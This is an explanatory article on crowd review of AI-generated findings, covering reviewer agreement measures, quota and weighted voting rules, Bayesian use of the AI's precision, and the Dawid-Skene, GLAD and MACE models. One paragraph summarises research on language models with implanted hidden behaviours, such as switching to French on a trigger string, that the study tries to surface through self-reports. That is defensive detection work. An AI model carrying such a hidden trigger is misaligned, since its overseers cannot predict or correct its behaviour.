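# Crowd review of AI-generated findings: combining judgments and measuring agreement

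## How a crowd reviews what an AI has found

In crowd review of AI-generated findings, several people judge whether an AI system's claims are true. A finding is a claim about one item, such as that a formula in a paper is wrong or that a shadow on a scan is a polyp. The reviewers are usually paid crowd workers or volunteers, and many have no training in the subject. Each reviewer votes on the finding, and an aggregation rule (in the simplest case, a majority count) combines the votes into a single verdict. Crowd review is appealing because AI systems can produce findings faster than experts can check them, and some of those findings are false.

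The idea predates today's language models. Detection software for CT colonography, a scan of the colon, marks spots that might be polyps, but many are folds of tissue or surgical clips. In *Distributed Human Intelligence for Colonic Polyp Classification in Computer-aided Detection*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2012) had online workers classify these candidates, and the workers' performance did not differ significantly from the software's. According to NIH, the US medical research agency, team member Ronald Summers wanted to understand why radiologists often ignore the software's correct findings. Radiologists were too busy to sit for experiments, so he recruited anonymous laypeople. The result shows that laypeople can usefully classify such images, but not that their votes added anything to the software's own results.

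### From finding to verdict

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and ran it over 2,500 published AI papers. One model looks for objective mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or a broken proof, and a second re-examines each candidate and discards those it judges false. One finding that passed both steps concerned a paper that described a dataset of 30 million pairs and reported training on the first 15 million. The checker flagged the passage and gave as its reason that the dataset holds only about 0.3 million pairs.

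The next step is to choose which findings people will review. Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, which gave them 316 findings. Their results therefore describe papers of that kind, and the checker's flags in other papers could be better or worse.

The instructions turn each finding into a question with a fixed set of answers. Here the reviewers decided whether the flag was a real mistake or a false positive, meaning that the original paper was right. They also recorded the type of mistake and whether it mattered. Small choices of wording change what a vote means. For example, a reviewer may think "30 million" is a typing slip. If the instructions don't say whether a typing slip counts as a mistake in the paper, votes will split for reasons unrelated to the dataset.

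The next step is to assign the flags to reviewers, which the project did differently from a crowd review. The researchers divided the papers at random among themselves, and each judged every flag in their share. They had the expertise, but they had also built the tool whose accuracy they were measuring. A crowd project would send the same flag to several strangers, perhaps five. It would also have to decide whether these reviewers may look up the dataset's documentation, since nobody can settle the claim from the page alone.

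Crowd projects also have to identify which reviewers are accurate. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, six experts classified 393 ultrasound clips by whether they showed B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lung. The researchers used 195 of the clips to train people on a phone app and kept the other 198 for testing. Over eight days, they collected opinions from the app's users, filtered them by each user's past performance and combined the rest by majority vote.

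The experts' labels on the test clips served as the reference standard, the answers against which investigators score votes and verdicts. Other writers call these answers gold labels or ground truth, terms that can make them sound more certain than they are, because a reference standard is often somebody's judgment too. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk in online posts, three raters relabelled 20 posts and agreed closely, but the researchers point out that the other 496 labels came from a single rater.

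### Confirming a finding or labelling the item afresh

A reviewer may either confirm or reject an AI's answer shown on the screen, or label the item without seeing that answer, in which case the investigators compare the two labels afterwards. The reviewer remarks that Bianchi and colleagues publish alongside their examples come from the first kind of task. For the dataset flag, the reviewer wrote, "The AI Checker Analysis is correct."

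Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used the second kind. They got language models with an implanted habit, such as replying in French whenever a particular string appears in the prompt, to describe their own behaviour. An AI judge read each description and decided whether it matched the implanted habit. A "yes" from the judge is an AI finding about another model's behaviour. To check it, the researchers gave six raters the same description and target habit as the judge and asked them the same yes-or-no question. The raters did not know the judge's answer or which of two competing methods had produced the text, and the researchers had fixed the written guidelines before rating began. The six raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models, so they were not a crowd.

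This second arrangement is blind review. In its fullest form, as in *Beyond the Flag*, the reviewers cannot see one another's votes either. When a blind reviewer and the AI give the same answer, they reached it separately. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may drift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

A drawback of blind review is that people asked to report any mistakes in a long technical paper may never look at the sentence the AI flagged. Showing them the finding tells them where to look. A compromise is to point to the passage but withhold the AI's claim about it, though this still reveals some information. For example, a worker who knows that software picked out a particular bump in the colon knows that something about it looked suspicious.

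### What the AI did not flag

People who review only an AI's findings can discover which of them are false, but not what the AI overlooked, because they never see it.

The reviewers in *To Err Is Human* confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 flags, or 83.2%. This is the checker's precision, the share of its findings that are true. Reviewing the flags could not show how many errors the checker missed, so the researchers ran a separate experiment. They took five papers that team members had co-written, made three copies of each, and inserted six errors into every copy. The checker caught 60% of these 90 errors on average. This is its recall, or sensitivity in medical research, the share of real errors that it finds. The estimate may be inaccurate because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those authors make by accident.

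Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested only how well AI systems catch planted errors. He put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and submitted the papers to a range of systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where he had deleted information. He did not measure false positives, so the system that caught 71 errors may also have raised many false alarms. A review of the flags would show how many were false.

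Reviewers can also check a sample of the items that the AI passed over. Kutsyk and Zieliński sampled the judge's "no" verdicts as well as its "yes" verdicts, which let them find errors in both directions. For one of their models, which had begun bringing up German nationalist history unprompted, 12 of the 48 votes on the judge's "no" verdicts went against the judge. Overall, measured against the majority of the human raters, the judge's "yes" verdicts had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80. The researchers had deliberately over-represented rare kinds of response in the sample, and a different mix would have changed the recall.

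### Verdict, agreement and accuracy

Suppose five reviewers vote on the dataset flag, and three confirm it while two reject it. The majority verdict is "confirmed". Five votes make ten pairs, and the votes match in four of those pairs (three among the confirmers and one among the rejecters), so raw agreement on this finding is 40%. If all five had confirmed the flag, agreement would have been 100%, but the flag could still have been false. Somebody has to check the size of the dataset to find out whether the verdict is right, because counting votes can't show that.

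*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowd fact-checking, distinguishes external agreement, the match between the crowd's judgments and the experts' labels, from internal agreement, the consistency of the workers among themselves. Only external agreement is direct evidence of accuracy, and only to the extent that the experts are right. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures in language research, makes the same distinction between reliability and validity, and warns that reviewers can agree strongly because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased. An instruction to confirm anything that looks odd would probably have this effect.

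The abbreviation IRA, common in this literature, usually stands for inter-rater agreement. It names a family of measures, so "an IRA of 0.8" means very little without the formula. James's comparison table has fourteen rows, including several versions of kappa and alpha, which correct for agreement expected by chance. Even the uncorrected measures differ. *Development, validation, and implementation of a Short Breast Health Perception Questionnaire* reports IRA in two ways, as the share of questions that every expert rated appropriate and as the share that at least 80% of them did. Both versions count only agreement that a question is appropriate, so a question that every expert rated inappropriate would lower the score even though the experts all agreed.

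Inter-rater reliability is closely related to inter-rater agreement, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Those who distinguish them do so roughly as *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* does, with agreement meaning how close the ratings are in absolute terms and reliability meaning how consistent they are. If one reviewer scores the severity of three bugs as 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, they rank the bugs identically but never give the same bug the same score. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* describes a plan to report both measures, and notes that high reliability can occur with low agreement, while the reverse is rare.

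Usage of "agreement" and "reliability" varies, however. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) defines interrater reliability as the extent to which independent raters produce similar labels, which other authors would call agreement. James's table lists Krippendorff's alpha as an agreement measure, while *Interface design recommendations for computerised clinical audit and feedback* lists it as a reliability measure. A measure's formula is therefore a better guide than its label. The distinction matters less for yes-or-no votes, because there is no scale on which one reviewer could rate consistently higher than another by a fixed amount.

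### A running example: 100 findings, five reviewers

In an invented example, an AI system reports 100 findings, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. Five reviewers judge every finding, and each is right 70% of the time. The 80% is close to the 83.2% that Bianchi and colleagues measured.

Prevalence is the share of findings that are true, here 80%. It can differ so much between two models in the same project that their average describes neither. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's study, 25 of 28 votes supported the judge's "yes" verdicts on the French-switching model, compared with 3 of 29 for a model that had learned to phrase things as requests for cooperation.

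"Right 70% of the time" also needs to be split into two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true findings that a reviewer confirms, and specificity is the share of false findings that a reviewer rejects. (The AI's own sensitivity is the recall discussed above, which covers all the problems that exist, not just those it flagged.) A reviewer who confirmed everything would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, but would still be right on 80 of these 100 findings. In the example, both rates are 70%, so the 500 votes divide on average as follows.

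| Illustrative calculation | Votes to confirm | Votes to reject | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 true findings | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| 20 false findings | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All 100 findings | 310 | 190 | 500 |

About 90% of the votes to confirm are correct (280 of 310), but only about 37% of the votes to reject are (70 of 190). The reviewers are equally accurate on true and false findings, but true findings are four times as common, so mistaken rejections outnumber correct ones.

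The example does not show how many problems the AI missed. At 60% recall, the 80 true findings would imply about 53 missed problems; at 90%, about nine. The five reviewers would cast the same votes in either case.

The last assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a finding is true, one reviewer's vote doesn't help us predict another's. If each of the five reviewers is right 70% of the time, the chance that they all wrongly confirm a given false finding is then 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If they instead share the same misconceptions and always err together, that chance rises to 30%, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before.

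## Majority votes, thresholds and the AI's own accuracy

The simplest way to turn five votes into a verdict is to count the confirmations and compare the total with a threshold. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, call this a quota rule, under which the group accepts a proposal if at least a set number of members vote for it, whichever members they are. With five reviewers, a quota of three is a simple majority, four is a supermajority and five is unanimity. A project can also set the quota at two, so that two confirmations outweigh three rejections, which can be the better rule when the AI is usually right.

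An even number of reviewers can tie. If each of four reviewers is right 70% of the time, they split two against two on about 26% of findings. If a coin toss settles those ties, the four are right 78.4% of the time, the same as three reviewers, so the fourth vote does not improve accuracy. Asking one more person or using other information, such as the AI's track record, is a better way to break the tie. When reviewers choose among more than two answers, the usual alternative to a majority vote is a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins even if fewer than half chose it.

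### Why five reviewers can beat one

Suppose again that each of five reviewers is right 70% of the time and that their votes are conditionally independent. The majority is right whenever three or more of them are right:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

The multipliers 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which reviewers are right. The three probabilities add up to 83.7%, compared with 70% for one reviewer. The same calculation gives 90.1% for nine reviewers and 97.4% for 21.

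The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) explains, it assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches 100%. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the idea that real groups approach 100% accuracy, because people who share misleading evidence make the same mistakes. A later section discusses this problem.

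Being right more than half the time overall is not always enough to meet the 50% condition. If votes are independent only once the truth is fixed, as in the running example, voters must be right more than half the time in each possible state of the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In crowd review, this means reviewers must meet the condition on true findings and on false ones. Suppose lenient reviewers confirm 80% of true findings but reject only 40% of false ones. If 80 of every 100 findings are true, each reviewer is right 72% of the time overall. Yet adding reviewers makes wrong confirmations more common, since a single reviewer would confirm 60% of the false findings and a majority of five would confirm 68%.

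This kind of leniency is a realistic worry. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), a study of crowd ratings of political statements, warns researchers to expect ratings that lean towards the positive end of the scale. Reviewers can also wrongly reject very specific claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a panel asked whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if the claim is true, most members may doubt it because the evidence also fits nearby figures. An AI finding that a dataset holds 0.3 million pairs rather than 30 million is similarly precise, so reviewers who can't look up the figure may reject it.

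### What each threshold does to the 100 findings

The table applies every possible quota to the running example, in which 80 findings are true and 20 are false. The figures are expected numbers from an illustrative calculation.

| Confirmations required | True, confirmed | False, confirmed | True, rejected | False, rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 79.8 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 16.8 |
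| 2 of 5 | 77.5 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 67.0 | 3.3 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 42.3 | 0.6 | 37.7 | 19.4 | 38.4 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 13.4 | 0.05 | 66.6 | 19.95 | 66.6 |

A majority rule confirms about 67 true findings and 3 false ones, so about 95% of the confirmed findings are true. It rejects about 13 true findings and 17 false ones, so a team that deletes every rejected finding would lose about 13 real problems. The rejected findings include so many true ones (44%) because, as with the individual votes, true findings are four times as common as false ones.

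Accepting all 100 findings without review would produce 20 errors. A majority vote of five reviewers would produce slightly fewer, 16, but a single reviewer would do worse than no review, with 30. Requiring all five to agree would exclude almost every false finding but also discard five-sixths of the true ones.

### Adding the AI's precision

A majority count does not account for how often the AI's findings are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, includes this as the starting odds. Before anyone votes, the odds that a finding is true are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Each vote multiplies the odds by the chance of that vote if the finding is true, divided by its chance if the finding is false. For a confirmation, this ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. A rejection divides the odds by the same amount.

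When a finding gets two confirmations and three rejections, the confirmations cancel two of the rejections, and the remaining rejection cuts the odds that the finding is true from 4 to about 1.7, a probability of 63%. The finding is still more likely true than false, so the project should confirm it if both kinds of error are equally bad. With one confirmation and four rejections, the probability falls to 24%, and the project should reject the finding. Two confirmations are therefore enough, and the expected number of errors drops from about 16 to 12.

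If a panel of four splits evenly, the votes cancel out and leave the odds at 4 to 1, so the panel should confirm the finding.

*Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) shows how to calculate the majority threshold that is most often correct from the voters' ability, the number of voters and the strength of the prior case for the status quo. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that a simple majority is the best threshold for an odd-sized group if the two possible states (here, the finding is right or wrong) are equally likely, the two errors are equally serious and each voter is as good at recognising one state as the other. An AI that is right 80% of the time does not meet the first condition, because its findings are more likely to be right than wrong.

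### When one error costs more than the other

If the crowd accepts a false finding, a journal may publish a correction to a paper that was right, which harms the author and must then be retracted. Suppose accepting a false finding does C times as much harm as rejecting a true one. The expected harm is then lowest if the project confirms a finding only when the odds that it is true exceed C. These are the odds in the running example.

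| Confirmations received | Probability that the finding is true | Odds: confirm if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 90% | 9.3 |
| 4 | 98% | 51 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 277 |

If a false acceptance is five times as harmful as a false rejection, the quota rises to three. If each false rejection counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm per 100 findings is about 29 units at a quota of three, compared with 50 at a quota of two. When a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful, the project needs four confirmations, and beyond 277 times even a unanimous vote is not enough to accept a finding. The quota falls when missing a problem is more harmful than a false alarm, as it may be in screening for polyps. If rejecting a true finding is four times as harmful as accepting a false one, C is 0.25 and a single confirmation is enough.

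Reviewers who are better at one kind of finding than the other need a more general formula. With sensitivity s, specificity t and prior odds O, the odds after k confirmations from n reviewers are

O × (s / (1 − t))ᵏ × ((1 − s) / t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The lenient reviewers above confirm most things, so a confirmation from one of them multiplies the odds that a finding is correct by only 1.33, while a rejection divides those odds by 2. Even if wrongly accepting a finding is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and the AI is right 80% of the time, the best quota for five such reviewers is three confirmations.

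All these calculations assume that reviewers are equally accurate. If some are more accurate, the best rule gives their votes more weight, as the next section explains. The calculations also assume that reviewers vote honestly. A reviewer who knows the quota might vote tactically, but Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that the best quota is the same whether voters are honest or strategic, provided they all want the correct decision. Crowd workers who mainly want to finish and get paid may not meet that condition.

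### Where the precision figure has to come from

With five of the running example's reviewers, two confirmations are the right threshold only when the AI's precision is between 70% and about 93%, assuming that wrongly accepting a finding is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If precision were 50% instead of the assumed 80%, requiring two confirmations would produce about 25 errors per 100 findings, compared with 16 for a simple majority.

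The crowd's verdicts don't directly give the AI's precision. The same 500 votes confirm about 70 findings under a quota of three and 87 under a quota of two, while 80 are actually true. The share of votes to confirm, 62%, is no better as a direct estimate. Someone who knows that the reviewers are right 70% of the time can work back from 62% to the correct 80%. But if the reviewers were right 65% of the time, the same 62% would imply a precision of 90%, and if they were right 75% of the time, it would imply 74%. Some statistical methods estimate both the reviewers' accuracy and the AI's precision from the pattern of votes, but they rely heavily on the assumption of conditional independence.

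A more direct way to estimate the AI's precision is to have experts check a random sample of its findings. A small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If 40 out of 50 findings prove true, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 67% to 89%, and for some values in that range a simple majority would be the better rule. The sample must also resemble the findings under review. The 83.2% precision that Bianchi and colleagues measured, for example, applies to papers with at least one potentially serious flag. The reviewers also must not have already taken the AI's record into account. If they confirm doubtful findings because the AI is usually right, adding its precision afterwards counts the same evidence twice.

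### Averaging answers on a graded scale

Many projects ask for a grade instead of a yes or no, such as how true a statement is on a six-point scale. The aggregation rule can take the mean, the median (the middle answer) or the mode (the most common answer, which researchers in this field often call the majority vote). Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) explain the choice in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* with the labels of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, which run from "pants on fire" through "false" up to "true". Suppose four people answer "pants on fire" and six answer "false" for one statement, while six answer "false" and four answer "true" for another. The mode and the median are "false" both times, although the second group has far more doubt. Numbering the labels from 0 to 5 gives means of 0.6 and 2.6, which preserve the difference.

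The same researchers acknowledge a theoretical flaw in using the mean. It treats the step from "pants on fire" to "false" as equal to every other step, and nobody has shown that it is. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that workers share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the average of many independent estimates approaches the truth only if the estimates are right on average. If most workers rate everything half a point too high, averaging a thousand of their ratings won't correct the error.

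To get a verdict from a mean, a project has to choose a cut-off, for instance by counting anything above 2.5 as true. When yes-or-no votes are scored 1 and 0, the mean is the share of confirmations, so the cut-off is a quota. Like any quota, it should depend on the AI's precision and on how serious each kind of error is.

### How crowd verdicts compare with experts' labels

In a 2020 study, Roitero and colleagues tested these choices on 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each statement on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels. They had to cite a web page in support, using a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' own sites. The averaged scores tracked the experts' labels about equally well on all three scales, but 22% of workers failed the quality checks on the finest scale,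 compared with 12% on the coarsest. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a hundred-level scale did slightly better, so any advantage of a fine scale is probably small.

The crowd struggled with fine distinctions, giving similar scores to statements that experts had labelled "pants on fire" and "false". When the researchers merged the six expert levels into two, the crowd's average scores for the two groups differed clearly on every scale. This difference in averages doesn't show that most individual verdicts are right.

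La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, measured the accuracy of crowd verdicts. They redesigned a task from two earlier studies, in which crowds had matched the experts' two-level labels only 57% and 58% of the time. Half of the statements counted as true, so guessing would have scored 50%. The new version recruited workers from a different platform, Prolific, and gave them fewer and more recent statements in a simpler interface. Accuracy rose to 81.7%. The team made all these changes at once and did not try to find out which ones mattered, so a project can't use the result to decide whether to spend money on better workers or a better form.

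The 81.7% accuracy also does not carry over directly to AI findings, because these workers judged politicians' statements and had no AI verdict to confirm. If a crowd were 81.7% accurate on both true and false findings from an AI with 80% precision, its verdicts alone would contain about 18 errors per 100 findings, hardly fewer than the 20 from accepting every finding.

Some evidence suggests that the mean is the best way to combine workers' ratings. Roitero and colleagues compared charts of the results and judged the mean best; with the mode, false statements tended to come out as truer than they were. La Barbera and colleagues found that the mean varied less between statements with the same expert label, but they found no statistically significant difference in error between the mean, median and mode. When they drew random subsets of the ten workers for each statement, agreement with the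 experts rose as the subsets grew, then levelled off at eight to ten workers. Condorcet's calculation also gives diminishing returns, so the levelling-off alone doesn't show whether the workers were making the same mistakes.

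## Weighting reviewers by their estimated reliability

A majority count gives every reviewer's vote the same weight, however accurate the reviewer is. Suppose two reviewers who are each right 60% of the time confirm a finding, and a third, who is right 90% of the time, rejects it. If the finding is true, the chance of those three votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If it is false, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144, four times as high. So if true and false findings are equally common, the majority verdict has an 80% chance of being wrong.

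The AI's record can change the result. If 80% of its findings are true, the odds that a finding is true start at 4 to 1. The three votes divide those odds by four, which makes them even, so the verdict depends on which error would do more harm.

Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted vote. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives the general form, in which each possible answer's score is the log of its prior probability plus one log term for every vote. If a reviewer is equally accurate on true and false findings, the weight of their vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. With natural logs, the weight is 0.41 at 60% accuracy, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%, so one vote from a 90% accurate reviewer outweighs five from 60% accurate reviewers. The weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below that, which means a vote to confirm counts as evidence against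 the finding.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Organizers seldom know in advance how accurate their reviewers are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates from the votes alone. They worked with patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

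The unknowns in their model are the true answer for each item, how common each answer is, and a confusion matrix for each reviewer. For each possible true answer, the matrix has a row listing how often the reviewer gives each answer. With yes-or-no votes, a reviewer who confirms 90% of true findings and 40% of false ones has the rows (90%, 10%) and (40%, 60%), equivalent to a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%.

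The likelihood is the probability of all the votes that the project collected, given a set of values for these rates. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

∏ᵢ [ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) ]

Here πₖ is the share of findings whose true answer is k, yᵢⱼ is reviewer j's vote on finding i, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the probability that reviewer j casts that vote when the true answer is k. For each finding, the inner product multiplies the probabilities of its votes, once as if the finding is true and once as if it is false. The sum weights the two results by πₖ and adds them, and the outer product multiplies these sums across all findings. Multiplying the reviewers' probabilities is valid only if their votes are conditionally independent given the true answer.

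The best estimates are the rates that make the collected votes most probable. No simple formula gives them, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing the answers and grading the reviewers:

1. **Start.** Take the majority verdict, or the share of votes to confirm, as a first guess at whether each finding is true. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes majority voting as the natural and common starting point.
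2. **Maximisation step.** Grade each reviewer against the current guesses. If a finding is true with a probability of 0.8 and the reviewer confirmed it, that counts as 0.8 of a correct confirmation and 0.2 of a wrong one. The average probability across all findings becomes the new estimate of the AI's precision.
3. **Expectation step.** Use the new grades and the new precision to recalculate, by Bayes' rule, the probability that each finding is true.
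4. **Stop.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle. The software behind *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) stops when the likelihood changes by less than 10⁻⁶ between rounds. *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a version that watches the confusion matrices instead and also sets a maximum number of rounds.

Each finding then gets the answer with the higher probability.

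The three reviewers above show how this can work without an answer key. Suppose they judge a very large number of findings, half of which are true, and the procedure assumes this even split and equal accuracy on true and false findings. The two 60% reviewers agree with each other 52% of the time, and each agrees with the 90% reviewer 58% of the time. The procedure can therefore identify the 90% reviewer as the one the others agree with most.

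In this illustration, EM first estimates each reviewer's accuracy from how often they agree with the majority. The weaker reviewers each agree with it 76% of the time and the strong one 82%, so the three look more alike than they are. When the strong reviewer disagrees with the other two, the first recalculation still gives the pair's answer a 69% probability of being correct. Over the next rounds the weaker reviewers' estimated accuracies fall, and by the sixth recalculation the strong reviewer's answer is slightly more probable. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and here the estimates eventually reach 60%, 60% and 90%, although after six rounds the strong reviewer's is still only 77%.

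### Test questions with known answers

A more direct way to grade reviewers is to mix in findings that experts have already judged. Counting each reviewer's right and wrong answers on those findings gives the confusion matrix without having to infer the truth. The ultrasound project described earlier used past performance to decide whose opinions to keep. Weighting opinions by the same scores can also make use of reviewers who are only moderately accurate.

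The estimates are rough unless each person answers many test questions. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 right has a measured accuracy of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. The weight at the top of that range is four times the weight at the bottom. If the project draws the 20 questions at random from findings of which 80% are true, only about four will be false, too few to measure specificity, which is how well a reviewer spots false findings. To measure it, the test needs a higher share of false findings than the AI normally produces.

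A reviewer who correctly rejects all five false test findings has a measured specificity of 100%. Taken literally, that means the reviewer never confirms a false finding, so a single confirmation from them would outweigh any number of rejections. The same problem occurs without test questions. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often gives estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by adding, in effect, eight imaginary votes to each row of a reviewer's matrix, 60% of them correct. This lowers the estimated specificity of the reviewer with five correct rejections to 75%.

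A project can combine test questions with estimation from votes. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) point out in *Whose Vote Should Count More* that fixing the answers to a few items in advance can improve the estimates for everything else. Reviewers who do well on those items get more weight, and their votes then help to estimate the reliability of reviewers who never saw them.

### Difficult findings and careless clicking

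Dawid and Skene's model assumes a reviewer is equally likely to err on every finding with the same true label. But some findings are much harder to check than others. A sum can take a minute, while a gap in a proof may take a day. A reviewer who received the proofs would therefore look less reliable than an equally skilled reviewer who received the sums.

Whitehill and colleagues' model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), adds a difficulty for each item. The chance that a reviewer answers correctly is

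1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the reviewer's ability and β is high for easy items and close to zero for hard ones. A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.25. Everybody's accuracy falls towards 50% as items get harder, so a mistake on a hard item costs a reviewer little.

Difficulty multiplies the weight of every vote on a finding by the same amount. If true and false findings are equally common, it can therefore reverse a verdict only indirectly, by changing the estimates of reviewers' ability. If the AI is usually right, difficulty can reverse a verdict directly, because votes on a very hard finding carry almost no weight and the verdict then depends mostly on the AI's precision.

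Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each smile was a Duchenne smile, one that involves the muscles around the eyes, and two certified experts provided the reference labels. GLAD's labels matched the experts' on 78% of the photographs, while majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Labeling every smile as non-Duchenne would have matched the experts on 64%.

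The paper's evidence for modelling difficulty comes from a simulation with 50 reviewers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad reviewers as 25 to 1, but this must be the wrong way round, because the good reviewers were right 95% of the time even on hard images, and a majority vote of 48 such people would almost never be wrong. The simulation seems to describe a crowd with only a couple of good reviewers, where weighting helps most. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, also extend Dawid and Skene's model, adding effects for how hard an item is, how well it separates good reviewers from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

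MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, accounts for reviewers who vote without looking at the question. It assumes that for each vote, the reviewer either gives the true answer or ignores the item and picks from a habitual mix of answers. The model estimates how often each reviewer ignores items and how they vote when they do. A reviewer who properly checks half the findings and confirms the rest unread will confirm every true finding and half of the false ones. In the running example, they would be right about 90 findings out of 100, but a confirmation from them only doubles the odds that a finding is true. A rejection from them is conclusive because, under these assumptions, they reject a finding only after checking it.

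Dawid and Skene's model also handles spammers. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the example of someone who chooses the first of two answers 90% of the time whatever the truth is. Both rows of that person's matrix are identical, so the vote cancels out of Bayes' rule. For yes-or-no votes, MACE amounts to a Dawid-Skene matrix restricted so that nobody does worse than chance. MACE has a greater advantage when there are many possible answers, because it then has far fewer rates to estimate than Dawid and Skene's model.

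### How many votes the estimates need

| Model | Rates per reviewer, two answers | Rates per reviewer, six answers | Extra unknowns per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accuracy per reviewer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dawid-Skene | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| MACE | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| GLAD | 1 | Designed for two answers | 1 (difficulty) |

If the same five people review all 100 findings in the running example, each casts 100 votes, about 20 of them on false findings. If 50 people share the work, each casts ten votes, about two of them on false findings, which is too few to estimate a reviewer's specificity. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) says that the full Dawid-Skene model often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns as real differences between people. One remedy is to estimate a single accuracy for each reviewer. Another, which Pullin and colleagues describe,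 is a hierarchical model that pulls each person's estimated rates towards the group average, so that someone with ten votes gets a weight close to the average.

Even 100 votes per reviewer may be too few. In the illustration above, the procedure has to distinguish a matching rate of 52% from one of 58%. With 100 findings, each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 findings, the standard error falls to one point.

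The Dawid-Skene model also needs at least three reviewers to estimate their reliability from yes-or-no votes alone. Two reviewers' votes can combine in four ways, and the frequencies of those combinations provide three independent facts. The model has five unknown rates for two reviewers, so many different sets of rates fit the votes equally well. Three reviewers provide seven facts for seven unknowns. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used the method to merge the labels that two language models gave to about 35,000 code comments. With six types of programming task, two raters provide 35 independent facts for 65 unknowns, so their labels alone can't show which language model is more reliable, however many comments they label. The 500 comments that the researchers coded by hand could help show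 this.

### When the weights are wrong

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) notes that EM finds only locally optimal estimates, meaning that no small change would improve them, but a very different set of values might fit better. In *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore use a separate statistical method to choose EM's starting point.

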